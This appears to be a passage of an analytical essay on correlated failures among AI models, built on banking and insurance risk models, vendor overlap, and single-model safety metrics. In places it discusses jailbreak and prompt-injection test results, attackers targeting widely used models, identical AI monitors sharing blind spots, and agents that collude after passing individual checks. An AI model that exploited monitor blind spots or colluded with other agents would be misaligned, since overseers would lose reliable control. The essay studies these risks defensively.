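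Unlike the unregulated market, the safer one had the surcharge and a ban on swaps on other banks' loans, and the simulation doesn't show how much each contributed to its safety. The simulation also assumed that a well-funded agency would pay whenever a seller of protection could not, which rules out the kind of failure that nearly happened at AIG. The regulator had to know every loan and swap between the banks. A bank buying protection would not have that information, and without the surcharge it would have no reason to want it, because every seller in the model charges the same fee to insure a given loan.

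## What must hold for the finding to apply to AI

Banks can each become safer while joint failure becomes more likely, and society can be worse off as a result. For the same to happen among companies that use or develop AI, five things have to be true:

1. The companies share exposures, and their own safety measures increase the overlap.
2. Their metrics cannot register the overlap.
3. Each company gains from making the same choice as the others.
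4. A joint failure costs far more than the same failures would cost separately.
5. Nothing outside the system absorbs the shock.

Whether there is any harm depends on the overlap, the extra cost and the lack of a buffer. Nobody corrects the harm because the metrics ignore interdependence and the gain is private.

### When a shared model makes joint failure more likely

Suppose two companies each run their own AI tool, and each tool independently has a 10% chance of failing badly in a given year. If both switch to the same commercial model, which has a 2% chance, the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2%, as in the two-bank example.

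The banks in Wagner's model divide two fixed assets between them, so sharing can never prevent a joint failure, but a company that switches AI models may get a much more reliable one. If the shared commercial model fails only 0.5% of the time, the chance of joint failure falls from 1% to 0.5%. For two companies, sharing raises that chance only if the shared model fails more often than the two separate tools would have failed together.

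This condition is easier to meet when many companies switch. With ten separate tools, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.16%, so a shared model makes such a year more likely unless its own yearly chance of failure is no higher than that.

Attackers can also make a shared model less reliable. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, study groups of AI agents, which are models that take actions such as making payments or changing records. They point out that an attacker who breaks a widely used model gains more with every agent that runs on it, while the cost of the attack may hardly change. Such a model is also likely to be the best defended, so they find that it becomes the better target only once enough agents depend on it.

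They also show why adding agents doesn't dilute this risk. Suppose a fault in the shared model occurs in 1% of periods and adds 100 to each agent's loss. In a very large group, the agents' unrelated mistakes average out, but the fault affects every agent. Periods with the fault make up one-fifth of the worst 5% of periods, so the average loss per agent in that worst 5% is at least 20 higher than the ordinary loss, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their own numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet estimated the real ones.

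Companies can be linked without using the same model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists other links between developers, including shared training data, cloud providers, test suites, outside software tools and staff who move from one laboratory to another. Nagaraj and Lee write that agents built on different models can fail together if they copy one another more under stress.

The banking result requires a protective step that itself makes the companies more alike, so an overlap that already existed is not enough. If ten companies rent computers from one cloud provider and one of them makes its AI more accurate, the ten can still fail together, but the improvement did not create that risk.

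### What companies can see, and what they gain

Two models that each refuse 970 of 1,000 harmful requests would have the same scores whether they comply with the same 30 requests or with 30 entirely different ones. Mehta observes that current safety policies and tests for dangerous capabilities cover single models or single releases. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about agents that pass every individual check and then collude when they interact.

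The scores do limit how often two models can fail together. Joint failures cannot be more common than the better model's failures, so if one model fails on 0.1% of requests, joint failure cannot exceed 0.1%. In the two-bank example, joint failure could rise while this upper limit fell, because the limit started far above it. Ignoring overlap therefore matters most when individual failures are still fairly common, or when even a very rare joint failure would be a disaster. The omission can be fixed in principle, since anyone with both developers' answers to the same 1,000 requests could count the shared failures.

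Even if companies could see the overlap, they might not want to reduce it. A deployer has good reasons to choose the model with the best record, and those reasons don't get weaker when its competitors choose the same one. It might choose a different model if failing alongside its competitors were much worse for it than failing alone, but in many businesses failing alone seems likely to be worse. A shop loses customers to other shops when only its own ordering system breaks down, but not when every shop's system breaks down on the same day.

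A developer's private gain is less obvious. The developer benefits from adopting a safety method that works elsewhere, but it also wants its model to be different enough to sell.

### Extra cost and outside help

The harms from many AI failures add up. If the shopping assistants at two shops recommend the wrong shoe size, the harm is about twice what it would be at one, so customers are better off if both shops use the more reliable assistant. Joint failure does more harm than separate failures would when the victims of one failure would normally turn to somebody else. A hospital whose triage software is down can send patients to the next hospital, unless the same software is down there too.

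The safer the shared model is, the more a joint failure has to cost before sharing is worse for society. In the two-bank example, where individual risk falls from 10% to 2%, a joint failure has to cost more than 18 times as much as a single one. If a shared model lowers the risk only to 5%, the threshold is 4.5 times. If the risk stays at 10%, the threshold is 2, so sharing is worse whenever a joint failure costs more than two single failures combined. The argument is therefore strongest where companies adopt the same model for convenience or price and get little extra safety, although such a switch is hardly a hedge.

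Outside help reduces the harm from a joint failure. It can come from staff who can still do the work by hand, competitors who don't use AI, and vendors with spare capacity. But help that is adequate for single failures may run out in a joint one. A backup vendor with room for two extra customers can rescue ten companies that fail in different months, but only two if they all fail on the same day.

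In finance, central banks can lend when nobody else will. Mehta notes that nothing comparable exists for the spread of a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Financial supervisors have tools for system-wide trouble, but according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), these tools focus on human failure rather than failures that emerge when AI agents interact.

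### No prices and little debt

In the crises of 1987 and 2022, falling prices led to selling that pushed prices down further. Most uses of AI have no such feedback loop. For example, a hospital's triage software doesn't get worse when another hospital stops using it.

This rules out only one of the two mechanisms, because prices play no part when two banks fail together from owning the same assets, as in Wagner's model. Debt still matters there, because it turns a loss into a failure. For the result to apply to AI, the systems need a similar threshold, such as a number of wrong decisions beyond which staff can no longer correct them in time. Without one, harm grows in proportion to the number of errors, and the expected total is the same whether or not the errors occur together.

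Feedback can also occur without prices. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, agents that rely on each other's output can amplify an initial error, and the more they defer to one another, the more they amplify it. But the lack of a market means one source of early warning is missing. Banks' trading partners constantly reassess how risky each bank is and charge it accordingly. Mehta points out that no such market continuously reprices the risk from an AI laboratory.

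### Faults that developers can patch

A developer can correct or withdraw a faulty model, which isn't possible with a bad mortgage. Sharing a model may even help, because its developer can fix it for every customer at once, while ten companies using ten different tools would need ten repairs.

Nagaraj and Lee reply that some harm is irreversible. A patch does not recover stolen data or a payment that the bank cannot reverse. They calculate the share of harm a company can undo as the chance of detecting it in time multiplied by the chance of then putting it right. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the company undoes 72% of the harm on average, leaving 28%. An attacker who tampers with the logs can lower the chance of detection just when the damage is greatest.

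A further proof shows that, for irreversible harm, no amount of detection or repair can replace preventing the action. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop such an action before it takes effect. This assumption holds for an agent working alone at high speed, but not for a payment system in which a person approves each large transfer first.

Patches can also cause joint failures, because an update that reaches every customer at once exposes them all to any flaw it contains, as the CrowdStrike case showed. Withdrawing a model stops its errors but also takes the model away from every company that relies on it. So the possibility of patching weakens the analogy a great deal for faults that come to light slowly and do reversible damage, but much less for other faults.

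### Safety work that protects others

A more serious objection is that making one AI model safer usually makes other people safer too. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) describes such a problem, where each firm's risk depends partly on how well other firms protect themselves.

In their main example, two airlines each decide whether to pay for baggage screening. An airline without screening has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* of passing one on to the other airline in a transferred bag. An explosion costs the victim *L*. Screening costs *c* and removes the danger from an airline's own bags, but airlines do not screen bags transferred from another airline.

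Kunreuther and Heal set *p* at 0.2, *q* at 0.1, *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 185. If the other airline screens, an airline can pay 185 for screening or accept an expected loss of 200, so it screens. If the other airline doesn't screen, transferred bags add an expected loss of 100 to the cost of screening, for a total of 285. Without screening, the total is only 280, because a transferred bomb adds to the loss only if a bomb in the airline's own bags hasn't already destroyed the plane. The airline therefore doesn't screen either.

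Both airlines may end up screening, at a cost of 185 each, or neither may, at a cost of 280 each. Both outcomes are stable when *c* lies between *pL*(1 − *q*) and *pL*, here between 180 and 200. An airline that screens lowers the other's expected loss, so the typical failure is too little protection.

The incentive can almost vanish in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers and ten computers, an owner whose neighbours are all unprotected would pay at most about 77 for protection. With fifty computers, the owner would pay at most about 1, because another computer would almost certainly infect theirs anyway.

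AI agents that exchange messages resemble this network. If one company's agent resists malicious instructions, it is less likely to pass them on to other companies' agents. Nagaraj and Lee apply Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning to such agents and conclude that companies spend too little on prevention. The shortfall grows with the danger each company poses to its neighbours.

The airline model doesn't refute Wagner's, because it leaves out the conditions his result depends on. Kunreuther and Heal assume that several failures do no more damage than one, and screening doesn't make the two airlines' bags more alike. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to agents that differ from one another, but still considers an event that can happen only once.

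One safety measure can have both effects. If every company installs the same AI filter against malicious instructions, each company's filter protects its neighbours, as screening does, but anyone who finds a way past the filter can reach every company. Nagaraj and Lee warn that identical AI monitors share blind spots in this way. Whether the filter helps overall depends on how many attacks it stops and how much damage the remaining ones do, so the answer can't be determined in advance from either model.

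Kunreuther and Heal also describe protection that harms the neighbours. If one of ten houses has a visible burglar alarm and a burglar picks one of the other nine at random, each of those has an 11% chance of a burglary instead of 10%. A hidden device helps protect others too, because thieves cannot tell which targets to avoid. They cite a study of hidden tracking devices in cars, which found that buyers received less than a tenth of the devices' benefit to society. An AI model that visibly refuses harmful requests is more like the visible alarm than the hidden device if a misuser can easily try another model.

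### When one weak model is enough

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer to examine three ways a system's safety can depend on individual efforts. Varian illustrates them with the defence of a city. Safety depends on total effort if the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work. It depends on the weakest link if attackers can climb over the lowest part of the wall, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

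In Varian's model, the builder who gains most relative to the cost does all the work under total effort, and the wall ends up weaker than it should be. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, safety depends on the builder who gains least relative to the cost, and nobody has a reason to build higher than that builder. As more builders with varying costs join, the system tends to become safer under total effort and less safe under the weakest link.

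AI safety includes all three cases. When developers look for flaws in software they all use, their efforts add up to a total. A company that can switch instantly between several models needs only one of them to work, which is the best-shot case. Someone who wants help with a crime and can use any of twenty models needs only the least protected one, so the public's protection depends on the weakest link.

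Variety among models therefore helps against some dangers and hurts against others. Suppose two models each go wrong on 3% of inputs:

| | Both models go wrong | At least one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 3% | 3% |
| Independent errors | 0.09% | 5.91% |

The two figures in each row add up to 6%, the sum of the models' individual error rates. As long as those rates stay the same, reducing the chance that both models fail raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. Independent errors are far better for a company that uses the second model to check the first, but they nearly double the public's risk that at least one model will explain how to make a poison. With ten independent models, the chance that at least one complies with a given request is 26%.

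Joint failure also does little more harm than a single failure when a misuser can get the same dangerous instructions from any one model. Against this kind of misuse, it would be better for all the models to have the same weaknesses, provided each refused as often as before, and better still for each to refuse more often.

### Insufficient, wasted or harmful

Critics of local safety work may mean that it is insufficient, that it is wasted, or that it raises total risk. These claims need different evidence. Suppose two companies' AI systems each fail on 4% of days, and both fail on 1% of days. Each company then improves its own system until it fails on only 2% of days. The improvement could have any of these effects on the two together:

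| | Each system fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| Joint failure falls | 2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Joint failure stays the same | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Joint failure rises | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Each company sees its failure rate halve in all three cases.

If joint failure falls to 0.5% and society can tolerate only 0.1%, the safety work was useful but insufficient. To support this claim, a critic has to show only that a dangerous amount of joint failure remains, not that the companies' efforts caused it.

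If joint failure stays at 1%, the safety work did not reduce that danger, but it was not wasted, since it prevented most of the single failures. Safety work is wasted only if total harm stays the same. That can happen when a developer strengthens a model that was already harder to misuse than its competitors' models, and misusers switch to another model. Researchers would have to track the misusers to find out, because misuse of the improved model would fall whether they stopped or switched.

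If joint failure rises to 2%, total risk rises only if a joint failure does more than six times as much harm as a single failure, after counting any outside help. A critic would also have to show that the safety work made joint failure rise more than it otherwise would have, for instance because both companies adopted the same model or filter.

Safety work can raise total risk in other ways. Nagaraj and Lee show that better detection can push an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards irreversible attacks that detection cannot stop. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable when people leave the work to one another. Neither effect requires the companies to use similar models, so a test of how often models fail together could miss both.

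## Companies that use AI: shared models, second vendors and insurance

A company that depends on an AI model can hedge by choosing the model with the best test results, adding a second vendor, or buying insurance, but these hedges affect joint failure differently. If every company chooses the same model, they can all end up worse off. A second vendor rarely makes joint failures more common, but it protects a company less than multiplying the two vendors' failure rates would suggest. An insurer may be unable to pay if many clients claim at once.

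### Choosing the best-tested model

Companies that choose models by test results will often choose the same one, and the market offers few alternatives. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Sharing a model can make joint failure more likely, as the previous section showed.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a harm that can occur without any breakdown. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

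Suppose one candidate in a large pool is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters independently put the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and otherwise far down the list. The vendor's algorithm puts that candidate first 80% of the time. A firm then has these chances of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
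|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, instead of the 42% it would have if both used independent recruiters. Two independent teams of recruiters would find that candidate 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a shared algorithm, because both firms miss anyone the algorithm misses.

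Unlike the banks in Wagner's model, these firms lose out themselves, so both would gain from an agreement to keep their own recruiters.

The loss occurs only if the algorithm is moderately better than the recruiters. If it found the outstanding candidate more than 84% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. If it found that candidate less than 75% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better with its own recruiters.

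Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the runner-up in that ranking. The firm that hires second then does better with a new, independent ranking than by choosing the next candidate in its rival's. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

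These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking but not others. In one such model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. The loss from sharing is also often small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with three candidates in which the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total, and one with three firms in which the loss is about 0.2%. But they can also construct cases in which the shared algorithm leads firms to hire people who cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

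Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 20 language models to rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In the simulated markets where firms used language models, they hired worst when they all used the same one, as the theory predicts, and best when each picked from the latest models of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy mattered more. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers judged the quality of hires by their own ratings of a subset of the résumés.

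When 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because more firms wanted them.

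### Adding a second vendor

Suppose two vendors are each down on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, both are down on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Correlation measures how far the outages coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always happen together. If each vendor fails with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

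At a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.01% + 0.297%, or 0.307% of days, which is about once every 11 months.

The second vendor is still worth having, since it prevents 69% of the company's outages, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to prevent 99%. Even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the number of days on which both vendors are down. Correlation multiplies joint outages by a larger factor when the vendors are more reliable. If each is down on only 0.1% of days, a correlation of 0.3 makes joint outages about 300 times as common as under independence.

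Adding a backup vendor can reduce each company's outages without making joint outages more common. Suppose company 1 uses vendor A and company 2 uses vendor B, each vendor fails on 1% of days, and the correlation between their failures is 0.3. Both companies are then without service on 0.307% of days. If each adds the other's vendor as a backup, it loses service only when both vendors fail, so its own outages fall from 1% to 0.307% of days, while joint outages stay at 0.307%. The banks' asset swap has a different effect on the system because each bank takes on the other's losses, whereas a company can ignore a failure of its backup as long as its main vendor works. The outage figures assume that the backup has enough capacity for everyone who switches to it.

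Some companies split their work between two vendors, which helps less than keeping one in reserve. In the earlier example based on Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, a shared fault that struck in 1% of periods and caused each agent a loss of 100 raised the average loss in the worst 5% of periods by 20. Suppose a company now runs half its agents on each of two models with independent faults. Each fault adds only 50 to the average loss per agent, but faults occur in almost twice as many periods, so the average loss over the worst 5% still rises by 20. The split does help in the worst 1% of periods, where the extra loss drops from 100 to about 50.

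Nagaraj and Lee conclude that using varied models can stop an attack from spreading between agents but does not lower the minimum level of common risk. Only preventing the fault or cutting the shared dependence lowers that minimum. They therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance rather than relying on monitoring. Their proofs do not show how much real vendors have in common, which determines whether a second vendor cuts the dependence.

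A company's second AI vendor may have a lot in common with its first, and may even sell a product built on the first vendor's model. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a report, written with Zurich Insurance Group, on weaknesses shared by AI systems that seem independent. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report warns that companies with several AI providers may still suffer simultaneous failures, because the systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the consequences could spread across companies and industries.

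The small number of AI providers limits how far a buyer can avoid relying on the same ones as other companies. If every company picked two of the same three providers, any two companies would share at least one.

### When two models make the same mistake

Wrong answers are often harder to notice than outages. A company that uses a second model to check the first is protected from them only if the second does not make the same mistake.

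Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no connection between them.

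This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those. Checking one against the other then misses errors on 5% of questions. If two newer models are both wrong on 3% of questions but give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, the check misses 2.4%. So errors can become more alike while the harm from them falls. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge a benign reason for some of the agreement, which is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may be more likely to give those.

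More recent tests suggest that the overlap is often large enough to make a check unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them got only 84.3% right. The best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because it counted weak and strong models equally.

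*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern for computer programs. Combining programs written by different models helped more than combining several written by the same model. But the strongest pair of models reached 97% reliability, while the better model of that pair reached 98% alone.

How much models' errors overlap varies with the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test were answered wrongly by every model, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that attempted them. A company therefore can't assume that a second model will protect it as well in one kind of work as in another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out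 that a company can't rely on vendors' names either; it would have to measure how similar the models are.

### Better models in simulated markets

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when many AI models act in the same market. They divide each trader's action into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a residual, which is everything else. Residual correlation is how strongly two models' residuals move together.

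If N traders each have a residual variance of σ² and their average residual correlation is ρ, the variance of their average residual is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the part divided by N, because independent quirks cancel out. It doesn't change ρσ², so the total can't fall below that amount.

To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the results. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, and correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

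A single model had a residual variance of 0.021, and averaging could not lower it below 0.010. By the formula, averaging two models lowers the variance to about 0.0155, and averaging eight lowers it to about 0.0114. If the eight models were independent, averaging them would lower it to 0.0026.

Residual correlation rose with the average capability of the two models in a pair, whether measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by ratings based on users' votes. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

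That conclusion needs more evidence. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect like the one Kim and colleagues found with hundreds of models. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, which makes the link with capability less certain than it appears from the statistics.

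Not all residuals are errors. If several models sensibly buy less when prices are volatile, that counts towards residual correlation. The floor also depends on σ² as well as ρ, so it could fall if better models behave more alike but have smaller residuals. Ross and colleagues recognize this possibility, but their experiment shows only that the correlation rises with capability, not that the floor does.

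They then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. AI traders, all running the same model, replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. For each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value when there were more AI traders. When one model ran every trader, the price error was largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, because it placed the most cautious orders.

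In another set of runs, every AI trader also received eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. Adding AI traders now made prices less accurate. When every trader was an AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the comments mixed good and bad news, all the models traded in the right direction every time.

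The traders' similarity therefore helped when their information was accurate and did damage when it was false. But each simulated market used only one model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of vendors would have done better. The theory suggests it would not have, because all the traders read the same comments. People who believed the comments might have made the same trades, but the experiment had no human traders for comparison. Ross and colleagues also stress that real markets are more complicated and that they don't know whether the result applies outside finance.

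Researchers also haven't settled why better models behave more alike. Ross and colleagues suggest that models learn the same patterns from overlapping training data, or that training on human preferences pushes them towards the same responses. The first suggestion resembles the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the hypothesis that models converge on one internal representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images.

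*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) disputes the evidence for that hypothesis. The original study used 1,024 captioned images. For each item, it compared the ten others that a language model placed closest with the ten that an image model placed closest. When Koepke and colleagues repeated this for one pair of models, the two lists overlapped by 13.5%. When they drew the lists from 15 million items, the overlap was 0.8%. The two kinds of model matched on broad categories but not on fine detail.

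This weakens the claim that all models converge, but it is little evidence against convergence between two language models, because agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. A company's first and second vendors usually both sell language models.

### Why insurers struggle to price a shared failure

Insurance works best when clients' losses come at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, claims average $10 million a year, and an insurer with $25 million can almost certainly pay them all. If all the companies use one model and the losses come from a fault in it, claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

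The insurer has to charge for the money it keeps available. If investors want a return of 5% a year on that money, the premium per company is about $11,000 when losses are independent and about $60,000 when they come from a shared fault. Each company's expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, and many companies would refuse to pay $60,000 to cover it.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare AI risks with the usual criteria for what insurers can cover. They find that ordinary AI errors, such as a chatbot's false statements, largely meet the criteria, but that the failure of a widely used model does not, because the losses it causes are not independent, have no clear maximum and would cost too much to insure.

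A flaw in a popular AI model can cause losses in every industry and country at the same time, the reinsurance firm Gallagher Re warns in a white paper described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Hurricanes also cause many losses at once, but an insurer can offset them by covering houses in other regions. Insurers have few past AI failures from which to estimate the odds, and Trout and colleagues add that AI changes so fast that statistics on past losses soon become outdated.

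Insurers may already carry much of this risk without charging for it. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in "silent" coverage, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in replacing such policies with explicit ones. The concern is still reasonable, because a failure at one provider could lead to claims under thousands of policies that insurers wrote without considering such a failure.

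### What exclusions do to the remaining risk

Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, clauses that list AI-related losses a policy does not cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion. Leung and colleagues count 39 of 55 types of AI threat that it rules out. They found no product that covers an insurer's combined losses when one model fails for many clients. Their study relied on public descriptions of policies, not on the contracts.

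Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at AI model providers for now, though they acknowledge that this leaves businesses with less protection. An exclusion doesn't make the provider less likely to fail. In the example above, 1,000 companies would still lose $1 million each, and each would bear its own loss in the same week that its customers and suppliers bore theirs.

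Exclusions stop the damage from spreading through the insurer. Suppose the insurer had only $100 million and had not excluded the shared fault. It could pay ten cents for each dollar of claims and would then collapse, leaving other clients without cover for fires and accidents. AIG posed this danger in 2008. Companies can also prepare for an excluded loss, for instance by keeping savings or staff who can do the work by hand, but those that overlook the clause will wrongly believe they are covered.

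Excluding the risk altogether also removes a possible price signal, since a company then pays nothing extra for choosing the same model as everyone else. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers add a charge for risks that build up across their clients. This could make cover more expensive for users of the most popular model, much as the proposed surcharge on credit default swaps would discourage the most dangerous swaps.

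Leung and colleagues consider three other arrangements that could cover some of the gap. These are shared pools, government guarantees and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A bond needs a clear trigger, such as a provider's outage, but that trigger may not match the losses companies suffer. Leung and colleagues expect companies to rely first on contracts with providers and on second vendors, though a second vendor helps only if it can take over.

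If insurers found a way to cover shared failures, companies might use AI more. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. Trout and colleagues want insurance to give such companies the confidence to go ahead. If those companies then chose the same few models, a failure at one provider would affect more companies at once. Premiums could reduce this risk by giving companies a reason to choose different models.

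## Developers' safety metrics, which test one model at a time

Companies that choose a model by its safety record depend on what its developer measured. With each major model, leading developers publish a system card, a long report on the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser limits on subjects such as biology.

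These are some of the main results:

| What the tests cover | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single messages, about the same as Mythos 5 in longer conversations | As safe as GPT-5.6 Sol or safer on hard cases |
| Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals | No critical jailbreak of Fable found | Refuses 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol |
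| Prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | The most robust Claude model so far on an outside test | Resists 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace rare experts | The first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity |
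| The model's own misconduct | Slightly more than Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 | About half as many serious flags as Sol in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks |

The cyber jailbreak figures come from a separate announcement by OpenAI.

Some of these gains are large. Astra's failure rate on prompt injection, for example, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But the tests are deliberately unrepresentative. OpenAI builds its main test of harmful requests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the score doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. One set of jailbreak tests consists of prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half come from a model that OpenAI did not use in training, to check whether Astra also resists attacks it wasn't trained on.

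Another test lets the attacker adapt over a conversation and try again. Astra passes only if every attempt fails, which makes the test a much better guide to persistent misuse than a success rate per attempt. But the test directs every attempt at Astra, whereas a real attacker could spread attempts across several companies' models.

The scores are hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test questions change. Companies also differ in what they test. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through, while Anthropic tested Mythos in some sections and Fable in others. Most of the figures for other developers' models in Anthropic's card come from those developers' own publications or public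 leaderboards.

Anthropic's wider risk assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), covers several models, but all of them are its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest release, like the September one, as one model with two levels of safeguards. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), goes through a card with much the same chapters as the September one.

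### Repairing the same weaknesses

Suppose two models are each open to 100 kinds of attack, 20 of which work on both. Each developer has a test that finds half of all attacks, and fixes whatever the test finds, so each model is left open to 50. If both developers use the same test, 10 of the remaining attacks work on both models. If they use unrelated tests, only 5 do, because a shared attack still works on both models only if both tests missed it, which happens a quarter of the time. The developers' scores are the same in the two cases, although the first leaves twice as many shared weaknesses.

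Joint weaknesses fell whether or not the developers shared a test, so safety work still helps against joint failure, though sharing a test makes it less effective. The work would do harm only if the repairs gave both models new weaknesses in common, and in the shared-test case more than 10 of them. That could happen, for example, if both developers trained on the same flawed safety data.

Leading developers share some tests. Anthropic's card uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on the first and 42.4% on the second, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Once a model scores 100% on a test, the test cannot measure further gains in its ability, which is a blind spot for every developer that relies on it. Both cards also report an outside prompt-injection test called IPI,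 which OpenAI ran with the testing company Gray Swan.

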